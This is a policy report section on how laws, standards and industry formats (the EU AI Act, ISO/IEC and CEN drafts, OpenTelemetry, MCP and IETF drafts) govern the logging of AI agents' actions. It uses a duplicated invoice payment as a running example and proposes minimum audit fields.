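Article 12 is short partly because technical standards are meant to supply the detail, and two are in preparation. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging by all kinds of AI systems, and EN 18229-1 is a European standard written to match Article 12. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard provides the technical foundation and the European one adapts it to the Act. Providers will need both, because the European draft refers to the international standard for part of its requirements.

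In standards of this kind, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility, so the verb determines how much of a log entry is required. The 2025 draft of CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* uses them as follows.

| Subject | Verb | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Select the events to log on the basis of risk | Shall | None |
| Make related events traceable to one another | Shall | If needed to manage risk, relevant to the purpose and technically feasible |
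| Give each event a time stamp | Should | Precision appropriate to the event |
| Write time stamps in the common ISO notation | Should | None |
| Include a source, an event code, content and a severity | Can | None |
| Document the structure of the log data | Shall | As applicable |

An annex gives an example data structure. Providers may design their own but must describe it in the technical documentation.

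The draft also has a clause on what to log. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association VDE, lists error codes and messages, the severity and impact of an error, the failed operation, any retries, recovery steps, time stamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. This list goes further than Article 12. In the gloves example, the harness would record that the second payment was a retry after a failed operation, which would give an auditor good reason to call the bank. But the list doesn't include an identifier that the bank would also store, or the limits on the agent's authority. VDE also notes that the draft imposes no fixed schema.

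Under CEN's draft European standard, *prEN 18229-1*, the provider decides how much traceability a system needs based on the hazardous situations it has identified. If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must ensure that logs last long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it. This could extend retention well beyond the six-month minimum. A plausible case is an agent that wrongly rejects someone for a one-time scholarship.

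The draft sorts the events to log into groups, including events that help people analyse hazardous situations, events that may indicate a substantial modification, and events the deployer needs for monitoring. The draft also has a summary table of events, according to a contents page published by DIN (2026), the German standards body. This brings it closer to the second of the five levels of mandate, a list of events. For field names, the draft largely refers to the international standard and repeats the special rules for biometric identification.

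The draft counts an expected change that does not occur as an event, so a bank's missing confirmation would qualify. This is sensible, since a missing reply led to the double payment. But the draft defines harm as injury to health or interference with fundamental rights, and includes damage to property only if it can result in one of those. The loss of €1,840 would ordinarily not count as harm. A note in the draft explains that traceability, for Article 12, means that an authority or the provider can check from the logs whether the system was working as sold and within its intended purpose. A bank or supplier in a dispute would instead want the log to show who authorised the payment and whether it went through.

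There is a good argument for leaving so much open. According to the introduction to the international draft, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and the relevance of events can change. A list of fields that suited a medical scanner, a credit model and a face recognition system would be either very long or nearly empty. The argument is weaker for agents, because nearly all of them call tools, receive results and act on someone's behalf, so a list limited to those steps could be short. Letting each firm choose its own codes also caused problems in US swap reporting.

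### Where the standards stand

Both standards are late. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies responsible, to deliver standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and the Commission issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026, according to slides from the Council of the EU. They missed that deadline too, despite adopting measures in October 2025 to speed up their work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls these measures exceptional. They included a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

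National standards bodies voted on the international logging draft between November 2025 and February 2026, and Smith reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage. The project page in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* dates the international standard 2026 but still lists the European version as a final draft. CEN's catalogue lists 14 June 2027 as the forecast publication date for the European version.

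EN 18229-1 is further behind. It went to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after the due date in CEN's catalogue. The catalogue forecasts publication on 30 May 2027, which would leave providers of recruitment agents six months before the duty applies. The Commission also needs part of that time to review the text.

By late October 2026, only one standard for the Act's high-risk rules had been finished, and it covers quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents this standard as part of a broader suite. The standard tells providers how to organise compliance but doesn't prescribe what an agent's log should contain.

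### How a voluntary standard acquires legal force

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the European Commission has requested. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, those who follow it are presumed to comply with the law. Publication by CEN does not create that presumption. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission submits the reference for citation only after reviewing whether the text reflects the law.

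If EN 18229-1 is cited, the presumption means that an authority has to show why the logs of a provider that followed the standard are inadequate. A provider that chose another method has to show that its own logs satisfy Article 12. Most companies will probably prefer the standard, so it can become the normal way to log even though it is voluntary. Most providers would then log any field it requires, without an amendment to the Act.

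The Commission can write "common specifications" itself if standards fail to appear. The European Commission's *Article 41* sets two conditions. First, the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate. Second, the Official Journal must not have cited a harmonised standard for the requirement, and must not be expected to cite one within a reasonable period. For logging, the missed deadlines appear to satisfy the first condition. The second is harder to meet while CEN's catalogue lists a forecast publication date of May 2027.

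Common specifications give the same presumption but are harder to depart from, because a provider that does so must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. They could list required fields, but the Commission must repeal them as soon as the Official Journal cites a harmonised standard on the same requirement. A looser standard could therefore replace a strict list of fields.

In October 2025 the Commission was not considering this option for high-risk AI. Officials told EU lawmakers that they lacked the time and resources, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* (2025). A year later the Commission proposed to reform the whole European standards system. The proposal would set clearer deadlines, clarify when common specifications are available and cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, according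 to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The logging standard is forecast to be published four years after it was requested, which would only just meet that target.

The proposal would also allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the official bodies, under defined conditions. If legislators adopt it, an industry format such as OpenTelemetry's might gain a route into EU law that it lacks today. Knowing who writes such formats would then matter more. This is already an issue in the official process. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) addressed the openness of the organisations that draft those standards.

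### The United States: reports instead of logs

No US federal law requires companies to log what their AI agents do. The main federal effort is the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which NIST launched in early 2026 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CDO Magazine's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Advance Secure, Interoperable Adoption* (2026) lists its three pillars: US participation in international standards bodies, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

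Its early outputs were mostly requests for other people's views. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, describes a request for information on securing agents, listening sessions on barriers to adoption, and a concept paper on agent identity, with comments and submissions due in March and April. The identity paper is the most relevant to logs, because a record of an agent's action is of little use unless someone can link it to the agent and the person behind it. None of this is binding yet. Pillsbury expects that the resulting standards may influence procurement rules and financial supervision, which is how voluntary US standards often gain force.

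State laws are binding but cover a different subject. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines by the computing power used in training. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. All developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

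The statute requires the state's reporting channel to cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. These required fields go to a public authority, but only for a very small number of events, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The manufacturer is not a frontier developer, and a duplicate payment falls far below the threshold.

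New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in the payments news outlet The Paypers. An earlier version, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have required developers to keep details of their safety tests for five years beyond a model's deployment. Even those records would have covered only how a model behaved in tests, not what an agent did for a customer.

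Illinois's SB 315 goes further on verification. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors need evidence, so the law may indirectly lead developers to keep better records. But the audits check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and they do not require a company that uses agents, such as a glove manufacturer, to log anything in its harness.

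These laws fit their purpose, which is to keep the few companies that could cause a catastrophe from doing so. They leave a gap for ordinary agents because they bind the company that trained the model, not the one that gives an agent access to a bank account.

### Singapore's advice and China's general duty

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to decide what they want monitoring to achieve before they decide what to log, and to prioritise high-risk activities such as financial transactions and changes to database records. Under this advice, the manufacturer would log both payments. Compliance is voluntary, and organisations choose which fields to record.

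China relies on its broader Cybersecurity Law, which since 2017 has required network operators to monitor and record the operation of their networks and keep the relevant logs for at least six months. Many companies that run agents count as network operators. But a network log can show that a machine contacted a bank at 09:14 without recording which agent sent the request or on whose instructions.

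Standard terms for reporting AI accidents may be agreed before standard terms for logging everyday actions. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards authority, lists another international project, ISO/IEC 25870, on data elements for reporting AI incidents. It could help regulators compare reports from different countries, but a company can report accurately only if its own logs contain the required information.

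The table places each instrument on the five levels of mandate: a duty to log, a list of events, fields with fixed meanings, a fixed encoding, and submission to a regulator. No instrument requires a company running an ordinary business agent to record the agent's actions in fields with fixed meanings, or to share an identifier with the other organisations involved.

| Instrument | Who is bound | Level reached for agent logs | Fields named |
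|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12(1)–(2), 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | 1, with purposes that point toward 2 | None |
| AI Act, Article 12(3) | Providers of remote biometric identification systems | Part of 3 | Period of use, reference database, matching input, people who verified the result |
| ISO/IEC 24970, draft | Nobody directly | 2 and part of 3, voluntary | Error details, retries, time stamps, component and user identifiers |
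| EN 18229-1, draft | Nobody directly; presumption of compliance if cited | 2, voluntary | Mainly those for biometric identification |
| NIST's agent initiative | Nobody | None | None |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | None; incident reports go to the state | For incidents: date, reasons, description, internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | None; incident reports go to the state | None for agent actions |
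| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, with audits from 2028 | None | None for agent actions |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Nobody | Part of 2, as advice | None |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network operators | 1, for network logs | None for agent actions |

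## The log formats now being written for agents, and what vendors want from them

AI laws leave the choice of fields to companies, and most companies will probably log whatever their software already produces. OpenTelemetry, the open-source monitoring project, has written conventions for agents that several large software companies now support. With the default settings, however, a log that follows these conventions would leave out the amount, supplier and invoice number of the glove purchase. Two drafts submitted to the IETF would record more, but neither has official standing.

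### Agent, model and tool spans

OpenTelemetry uses the term "semantic conventions" for agreed field names and meanings, as distinct from how the data is sent. Wang points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) that two teams can send valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call means. An OpenTelemetry group has been working on conventions for generative AI since April 2024, according to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026).

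Three kinds of span do most of the work. An `invoke_agent` span covers an agent's whole run, a `chat` span covers one call to the model, and an `execute_tool` span covers one use of a tool. The end of the glove purchase would look like this, with explanations on the right that are not part of the trace:

```
invoke_agent purchasing-agent    09:02:10-09:15:05
├── chat model-a                 09:13:57-09:14:02   asks to pay
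├── execute_tool pay_invoice     09:14:02-09:14:32   error.type = timeout
├── chat model-a                 09:14:32-09:14:36   asks for recent payments
├── execute_tool list_payments   09:14:36-09:14:37
├── chat model-a                 09:14:37-09:14:41   asks to pay again
├── execute_tool pay_invoice     09:14:41-09:14:43
└── chat model-a                 09:14:43-09:15:05   reports the job as done
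```

Each field has one of four requirement levels. Software must always fill in required fields, and must fill in conditionally required fields when a stated condition holds. It should normally include recommended fields, and it records opt-in fields only if the user turns them on. The levels below come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

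| Question about the purchase | Field | Level |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of step was this? | `gen_ai.operation.name` | Required |
| Why did the step fail? | `error.type` | Required after an error |
| Which version of the agent ran? | `gen_ai.agent.version` | Required when available |
| Which model answered? | `gen_ai.response.model` | Recommended |
| Which tool did the agent use? | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended |
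| What did the agent send to the bank? | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Opt-in |
| What did the bank reply? | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Opt-in |
| What had the employee asked for? | `gen_ai.input.messages` | Opt-in |
| Who approved the payment? | None | |
| Did the money move? | None | |

The log records that the payment tool timed out once and worked once, but not that both calls were for invoice 4471, unless someone at the manufacturer has switched on the opt-in fields. Without those fields, an auditor who suspected a duplicate payment could not confirm it from the log.

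OpenTelemetry has good reasons for leaving out the content of prompts and replies. They are often large, so storing them is expensive, and they tend to contain personal or confidential data, which may fall under privacy rules and which the engineers who run the servers may have no right to read. A company that wants the content can put it on the spans, which suits testing, or store it separately with its own access controls and put a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with sensitive data or a lot of telemetry. But before the conventions moved to a new location in June 2026, their text still listed a common way to record those references as unfinished work, so an auditor could not count on finding them in the same place at every company.

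### Changes in every version

The conventions changed in each of the five versions from 1.37 to 1.41, which came out between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Greptime, which sells a database for telemetry, lists the main changes.

| Version | Changes for generative AI |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | Renamed the field for the model's provider; replaced one event per message with combined fields for the whole conversation |
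| 1.38 | Added quality scores, tool definitions and details of tool calls |
| 1.39 | Added conventions for the Model Context Protocol |
| 1.40 | Added a span for document retrieval and fields for cached tokens |
| 1.41 | Put the tool's name in the span's name; added workflow spans and reasoning tokens; separated remote agents from local ones |

Most of these changes are additions, and a program that reads logs can ignore unfamiliar fields. Renaming a field causes more problems, as when version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, warns that mismatched names make a dashboard show zeros without any error message. To avoid breaking existing programs, OpenTelemetry told developers whose software used version 1.36 or earlier to keep the old names unless the user opts in to the new ones, so both sets of names are in use.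 A law that had copied the field names from version 1.36 would have been out of date one version later.

In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions out of its main collection to let them develop on their own schedule. OpenTelemetry's page *Moved* now directs readers of the old pages to a separate repository, which already had 123 open issues in May, according to an index of OpenTelemetry projects. The repository had published no official release by 21 August 2026, Wang reports, and it labelled the conventions "Development", meaning that names and structures may still change. OpenTelemetry as a whole graduated in May 2026, but this did not make its agent conventions stable.

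### Software that claims to follow the conventions

In May 2026, Groves, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, ranked tools by how well their output matched the conventions. He jokingly calls the ranking "totally objective", and Datadog benefits when other companies' software sends data it can read. But readers can check the specific faults he names.

Agent frameworks from Microsoft and Amazon were close to perfect. Spring AI used the right names but sent every value as text, so a program has to convert "42" into a number before adding up token counts. Vercel's toolkit mainly used its own field names and included only some of the common ones. Langfuse and OpenInference ranked lowest because their adapters replace the common names in incoming data with their own.

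According to Groves' timeline, several toolmakers invented these private names in 2023 and early 2024, before a usable common vocabulary existed, so the names need not be attempts to trap customers. One toolmaker, OpenLLMetry, switched to the common names in early 2026. Still, Groves advises readers to inspect the data before trusting claims of compatibility. Many companies also write their own logging code, which he says ranges from perfect to "wildly off". OpenTelemetry has a tool called Weaver that compares field names with the official list, so a regulator could cheaply check the names, but not whether the values are true.

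### What the Model Context Protocol logs

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. If the bank offered its payment service this way, the harness would send a numbered request naming the tool and its arguments, and the bank's server would send a reply with the same number. These messages would contain the amount and invoice number that OpenTelemetry leaves out by default. MCP specifies how the two programs exchange messages but does not require either to keep them.

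In the 2025 versions of the MCP specification, the logging feature lets a server send diagnostic messages to the client, each with one of the eight severity levels used by syslog. The server's developer chooses what the messages contain, so the feature does not guarantee an audit trail. The specification separately recommends but does not require that clients log tool use for audit purposes, and it does not list which fields to record.

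OpenTelemetry's conventions for MCP address the problem that the client and server normally produce separate traces. According to Greptime, if both use W3C's Trace Context, the server's span appears inside the client's trace. But one participant in a July 2026 IETF meeting said that passing trace identifiers along works only in closed environments.

Another participant, quoted in IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), said that the next version of MCP would remove sessions. OpenTelemetry had added a field for MCP session identifiers only in version 1.39. A log format for agents can therefore lose a field when another group redesigns the protocol it records.

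### Two drafts at the IETF

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), an IETF draft, proposes a format for recording an agent's whole session. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and a draft expires after six months unless its authors renew it. Birkholz works at Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute for computer security. The draft doesn't list the authors' employers. For Heldt and Steele, the August version gives only e-mail addresses, Heldt's at a company domain, xor.tech, and Steele's at or13.io.

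A record in this format has five types of entry: messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events. A digital signature can protect the whole record. In the February version, a tool call must include the tool's name and arguments, so both payments would show invoice 4471 and €1,840. The time of the call and the identifier that links it to its result are optional. In OpenTelemetry, by contrast, every span has a start and an end, but the arguments are off by default.

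The draft's records are meant to help companies comply with the law, and its fields are matched to eleven common requirements from laws and industry standards. Some of the matches are loose. The AI Act requires biometric systems to log who verified a result, and the draft matches this requirement to a field called `contributor`. But that field has no place for a person's name. It records only whether the contributor was human, AI, mixed or unknown, and which model was involved. The August version still lists the 30-month retention period from the US memorandum M-21-31, which no longer applied by then.

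Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, start from disputes between organisations. Kühlewind works for Ericsson, which makes network equipment. In one example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. The user's agent dealt with a booking agency's agent, which dealt with an airline's agent, and the user cannot tell which agent made the mistake.

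They want each party to record its own part and pass along a shared identifier. The first version, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), proposes four types of record. In the glove purchase they would contain the following:

- an interaction record: the employee's request for 40 boxes of gloves
- a delegation record: the employee authorises the agent to spend up to €2,000
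- an action record: the bank receives a request to pay €1,840
- an authorization transition record: any change to the agent's permissions, such as a manager's approval of a higher limit

Delegation records would put the spending limit in a machine-readable field. OpenTelemetry's agent spans have no field for it. But the proposal is an architecture with examples, so engineers would still have to agree on the details.

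In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a session to set up a working group on the subject. Birkholz and a colleague with a Microsoft address supported the request, which the IETF declined on 6 July 2026. A revised draft appeared in September, but only as the two authors' individual work.

The IETF held a session on how agents communicate on 23 July 2026. In non-binding votes, participants favoured a working group by 154 to 51 but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38, according to the draft minutes. Only 42 people said they would implement the protocols, compared with 137 who said they would write or review drafts. The presenters came from Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose models and harnesses produce many of the records in question. The IETF could approve a format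 that still goes unused if the companies that run agents see no reason to adopt it.

### Who gains from a common format

| Company | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Easier sales to companies that need records | Secrecy of reasoning and internal prompts |
| Agent platform | Fewer separate integrations to maintain | Customers who stay because moving is difficult |
| Monitoring vendor | Can read data from every platform | Customers can switch to a rival; less to charge extra for |
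| Deployer | Can change suppliers and combine logs | Storage costs; evidence that others can use against it |

The companies that gain most from portability are already pushing for it. Without a common format, a large monitoring vendor such as Datadog would have to write a translator for every agent framework. A common format also lets it compete for customers who now use a small vendor's private format. Customers like portability too. Greptime cites a 2026 survey by Elastic, another monitoring company, in which 89% of organisations using OpenTelemetry in production called their vendors' compliance with it "critical" or "very important". That explains why vendors who sell to OpenTelemetry users want to comply, but it is weak evidence of what other companies want.

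Model developers are more guarded about reasoning, the text a model produces on the way to its answer. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw reasoning from users. A rival could use it to train its own model. The conversation-record draft lets a developer encrypt the reasoning and leave the readable part empty. An investigator would then know that the model had reasoned before the second payment, but would need the developer's help to read the reasoning.

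For deployers, the most awkward drawback of keeping logs is legal. In 2025, a US judge in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The court later ordered it to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed. OpenAI fought both orders, citing its users' privacy. US courts can punish a company for destroying records once it expects a lawsuit, but a company that never recorded who approved a payment usually has nothing to destroy. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise leaving optional log fields empty.

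Logs can also show that a company was not at fault. The manufacturer would gladly produce a record showing that the bank had accepted a payment but reported a timeout. But it has to choose its logging settings before it knows which side of a dispute it will be on.

### The email log that cost extra

A 2023 intrusion at Microsoft shows what can happen when a vendor sells logs as a premium product. That May, hackers whom the company linked to China began reading email that it hosted for other organisations. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated the intrusion, counted 22 affected organisations and more than 500 affected people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department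 alone.

The State Department discovered the intrusion in mid-June through a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records when someone opens messages and which application they use. Its staff had written an alert, named "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual entries in the log. The department had access to the log because it paid for a more expensive Microsoft licence. Customers with cheaper licences could not see the log, even though the same events were taking place in their mailboxes.

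The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published an advisory about the intrusion on 12 July. A week later, after discussions with CISA, Microsoft announced that it would give customers of its standard service detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other types of log data at no extra charge. It also extended the standard retention period from 90 days to 180. Microsoft had planned to start in September 2023, but CISA did not announce the wider logs for all federal agencies until February 2024. In its report that spring, the review board recommended that cloud providers and their customers agree on a minimum standard for logging, with that logging included in the basic price.

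Within a week of the advisory, and without a new law, Microsoft agreed to provide more detailed logs at no extra charge. But the victims included senior officials of a government that was also one of its largest customers, and an ordinary business customer would have had much less influence. Microsoft also had a case for charging, since detailed logs cost money to store and many customers never look at them.

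A common format would not have helped customers without the premium licence, because they had no log entries to put into it. M-21-31 was already in force, but it bound only the agencies, not their suppliers, so agencies had to buy whatever their supplier offered to get the cloud logs it required. The same could happen with agents if a law requires the manufacturer to log every tool call and its agent platform sells that log only with the most expensive subscription. The platform would gain a captive market unless the law also required it to supply the records.

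### What the market pays for

Two years after work on OpenTelemetry's conventions began, several major frameworks were producing data that followed them, though no law required it. If adoption continues at this pace, most new agent software may share field names for models, tools and errors within a few years. This evidence suggests that engineers' logs can become compatible without a law.

The fields reflect what those engineers need. The people who write and buy monitoring software check their token costs every month but rarely have to prove who authorised a payment. The conventions have separate fields for input, output, cache-read, cache-write and reasoning tokens, because each can affect the bill. They also include instructions to report the number of tokens billed when it differs from the number used. The agent and tool spans have no field for human approval.

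OpenTelemetry lets anyone add fields, so the manufacturer could easily start recording the approver's name. A bank could require that field from any company whose agents make payments, and an insurer could offer a discount for it. Such pressure could work well between businesses that have contracts with each other, particularly where one of them is large. Companies also have reason to improve their logs when they bear the cost of their own mistakes, as the manufacturer did when it lost €1,840.

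That reason is weaker when the loss falls on someone else. Suppose the supplier's agent overlooks both payments and reports the manufacturer to a credit agency as a bad debtor. The manufacturer needs the supplier's log to find out which records the agent checked and whether a person approved the report. But the supplier paid for that log, configured it for debugging and may have kept only a sample of its traces. A large customer could have negotiated better records in advance, but a small one probably could not. Someone with no contract, such as a stranger the agent mistook for the debtor, could not have negotiated at all.

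Customers also have little reason to demand that a field mean the same thing on every platform, as a regulator needs it to. One platform may record an approval when a person clicks a button, while another may record one when the amount is below a preset limit. Monitoring vendors would fix this difference if customers complained about it, as they do about token counts. But customers may never notice it, because each sees only its own logs and knows what the field means there.

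## Choosing the minimum fields

US regulators have erred by requiring both too many fields and too few. The CFTC asked firms for more than a thousand fields per swap, and many arrived empty. The FAA's older lists of flight recorder data left out the positions of the rudder and its pedals, and without them investigators needed more than four years to explain a 737 crash. To avoid both mistakes, a legislator can start with the questions that a reader of the log will have to answer, and require only the fields needed to answer them.

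### A test for each field

The procedure has four steps.

1. List the questions that an investigator, an auditor or a court would need to answer about an agent's action, such as "Did a person approve this payment?"
2. For each question, list the facts that decide it.
3. Take a complete record of a known case and delete one fact at a time. If every question still has an answer, do not require that fact.
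4. Leave out any fact that a reader can calculate from other fields, or look up in someone else's records through a shared identifier.

The number of tokens the model used fails step 3 because it affects the bill but not who is responsible for a second payment. The duration of a tool call fails step 4 if the log already has its start and end times. The invoice number passes because without it, nobody could distinguish two payments of one invoice from payments of two invoices for the same amount.

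Nian and colleagues give the formal argument for this procedure. They consider rules that a computer can check and assign each rule a set of required fields. A reader can decide whether a rule was followed only if the relevant log entries together contain all of its required fields. If a required field is missing from all of those entries, the rule is undecidable, however many entries there are. One missing field affects every rule that needs it. For example, without an approval field, an auditor cannot check a ban on approving one's own purchases.

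The result is slightly too strict, because a missing field prevents a verdict only when the verdict depends on it. For example, if a rule requires approval only for payments to new suppliers, an auditor can clear a payment to an established supplier without knowing whether anyone approved it. However, the cases that depend on a missing field are usually the ones in dispute.

The procedure also depends on someone thinking of the right questions, as the 737 investigation showed. Legislators can add a missing field after an accident, but only future logs will contain it. An unnecessary field takes up some storage and reduces privacy somewhat until a revision removes it. Leaving out a necessary field is therefore harder to correct than including an unnecessary one, which is a reason to include a field when it is unclear whether it passes the test, if it is small and contains little personal data.

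### Measuring what a log leaves out

Nian and colleagues also define measures for comparing logs. Four of them matter most for choosing fields:

```
coverage     = relevant actions with at least one entry / all relevant actions
fidelity     = share of the needed fields in the log, averaged over recorded actions
decidability = rules that a reader can decide from the log / all rules
attribution  = relevant actions with a complete chain of responsibility / all relevant actions
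```

Four relevant actions in the glove purchase are the employee's instruction, the first payment, the lookup of recent payments and the second payment. A log with OpenTelemetry's default settings records the three tool calls but not the instruction, so its coverage is 3/4, or 75%.

Suppose a reader needs five fields to reconstruct each call: the tool, the time, the arguments, the result and the person the agent acted for. The entry for the first payment has three (the tool, the time and the result, which was a timeout), and the other two entries have only the tool and the time. Fidelity is therefore (3/5 + 2/5 + 2/5) / 3, or about 47%.

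Now suppose the manufacturer has three rules. After a timeout, the agent must look up recent payments before it pays again. It may spend no more than €2,000. A person must approve the first payment to any new supplier. The order of the tool calls shows that the agent followed the first rule. Checking the other two requires amounts, payees and approvals, which the log lacks, so decidability is 1/3. Attribution is zero because no entry can be traced to the employee.

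Nobody can calculate coverage from the log alone, because the formula includes actions missing from the log. A regulator would have to run test tasks with known actions or compare the log with someone else's records. Nian and colleagues do not specify what score is good enough, and they have not yet used all their measures together in a full audit of one working system. The measures are therefore more useful to a legislator for comparing two lists of fields than for setting a pass mark.

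### Four proposals from 2026

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, an IETF draft without official standing, set a minimum for audit logs. The six authors work for security, cloud and identity companies and for OpenAI. They require audit events to record:

- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system that delegated authority, if there is one
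- the resource or tool
- the requested action and the decision to allow or refuse it
- the time and an identifier that links related events
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any withdrawal of access or other countermeasure, and its cause

These fields suit the draft, which is about whether an agent had permission to act. For the glove purchase, they would record two requests to pay, both allowed. They need not include the amount or whether either payment went through.

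*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a format that follows each action from proposal to effect. It has eight parts: the tool call that the model proposed, the verdict of any automatic checks, human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the information the agent had used, the versions of its code and tools, and any delegation from one agent to another. Recording both the proposed and the executed call is useful because a harness can repeat a request without informing the model.

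Another IETF draft, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), has twelve mandatory fields. Six identify the entry and fix its place in the log. The other six record the agent's identifier, its version, how thoroughly its identity has been verified, and the type, details and outcome of the action. The outcome must be success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists seven kinds of information: the purpose of the task, the authority behind the call, the call's inputs, its outputs, the state of the delegation chain, the decisions of automatic checks, and links to whatever led to the action.

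| Fact | Kasselman and colleagues | Bindschaedler and colleagues | Sharif | Surapani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting agent | Required | Identity of the recorder only | Required | Part of the delegation chain |
| Person for whom it acts | Required if there is one | Not listed; names a requesting agent | Not mandatory | Included |
| Limits of its authority | Not listed | For delegation between agents | Not mandatory | Included |
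| Arguments of the action | Not listed | Included | Depends on the type of action | Included, with sensitive parts removed |
| Outcome | Not listed | Included | Required | Tool's output |
| Verdict of automatic checks | Required | Included | Part of the outcome | Included |
| Human approval | No separate field | Included | Optional, for human intervention | Included |
| Versions | Not listed | Agent and tools | Agent; model optional | Not listed |
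| Information used | Not listed | Included | Optional fingerprint | Included |

All four include the requested action and, in some form, whether a check allowed it. The most surprising omission is the model version, which none of them requires. A company can replace the model without changing the agent's own code, and an investigator who finds a fault needs to know which other agents have the same fault.

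The link between an agent's actions and a person also deserves more attention than it gets. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems. Strata sells identity software, so it has a commercial interest in this problem, but even if the true figure were much higher, many actions still couldn't be traced to a person.

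Sharif's draft also shows why fixed values need careful definitions. A separate field records whether an entry was written before or after an action. "Success" means that the action worked if the entry was written afterward, but only that the agent had permission to proceed if it was written beforehand. A program that counted successes without checking that field could count one payment twice, or count a payment that never happened.

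### A minimum of thirteen fields

Applying the test to the glove purchase and the rules discussed so far gives the following set.

| Field | Definition | Question it answers | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Stable identifier of the agent and of the organisation that runs it | Who acted? | Deployer |
| Delegation chain | The person who gave the instruction and every agent that passed it on | On whose behalf? | Deployer; each agent that delegates |
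| Limits | Purpose, ceiling and expiry of the agent's authority, and whether the ceiling is per action or for the whole task | Did the agent stay within its authority? | Whoever grants the authority |
| Task | Identifier shared by all records of one task | Which actions belong together? | The first harness involved |
| Action | Type of action, from a fixed list, and the party or system it affects | What kind of action was it? | Harness; recipient |
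| Terms | The details that determine the effect, such as payee, amount, currency and invoice | What exactly did the agent request? | Harness; recipient |
| Request | Identifier of a single attempt, which the recipient also stores | Which of the recipient's entries matches this one? | Harness creates it; recipient stores it |
| Time sent | Date, time and time zone at which the request left the harness | In what order did things happen? | Harness |
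| Check | The automatic rule applied, its version and its verdict | Did a control allow the action? | Harness or a separate gateway |
| Approval | Not required, given, refused or missing; if someone answered, who, when and what they saw | Did a person agree to this action? | Approval system |
| Outcome | Confirmed, refused or unknown, with the time and the source of the information | Did the action take effect? | Recipient; harness until the recipient answers |
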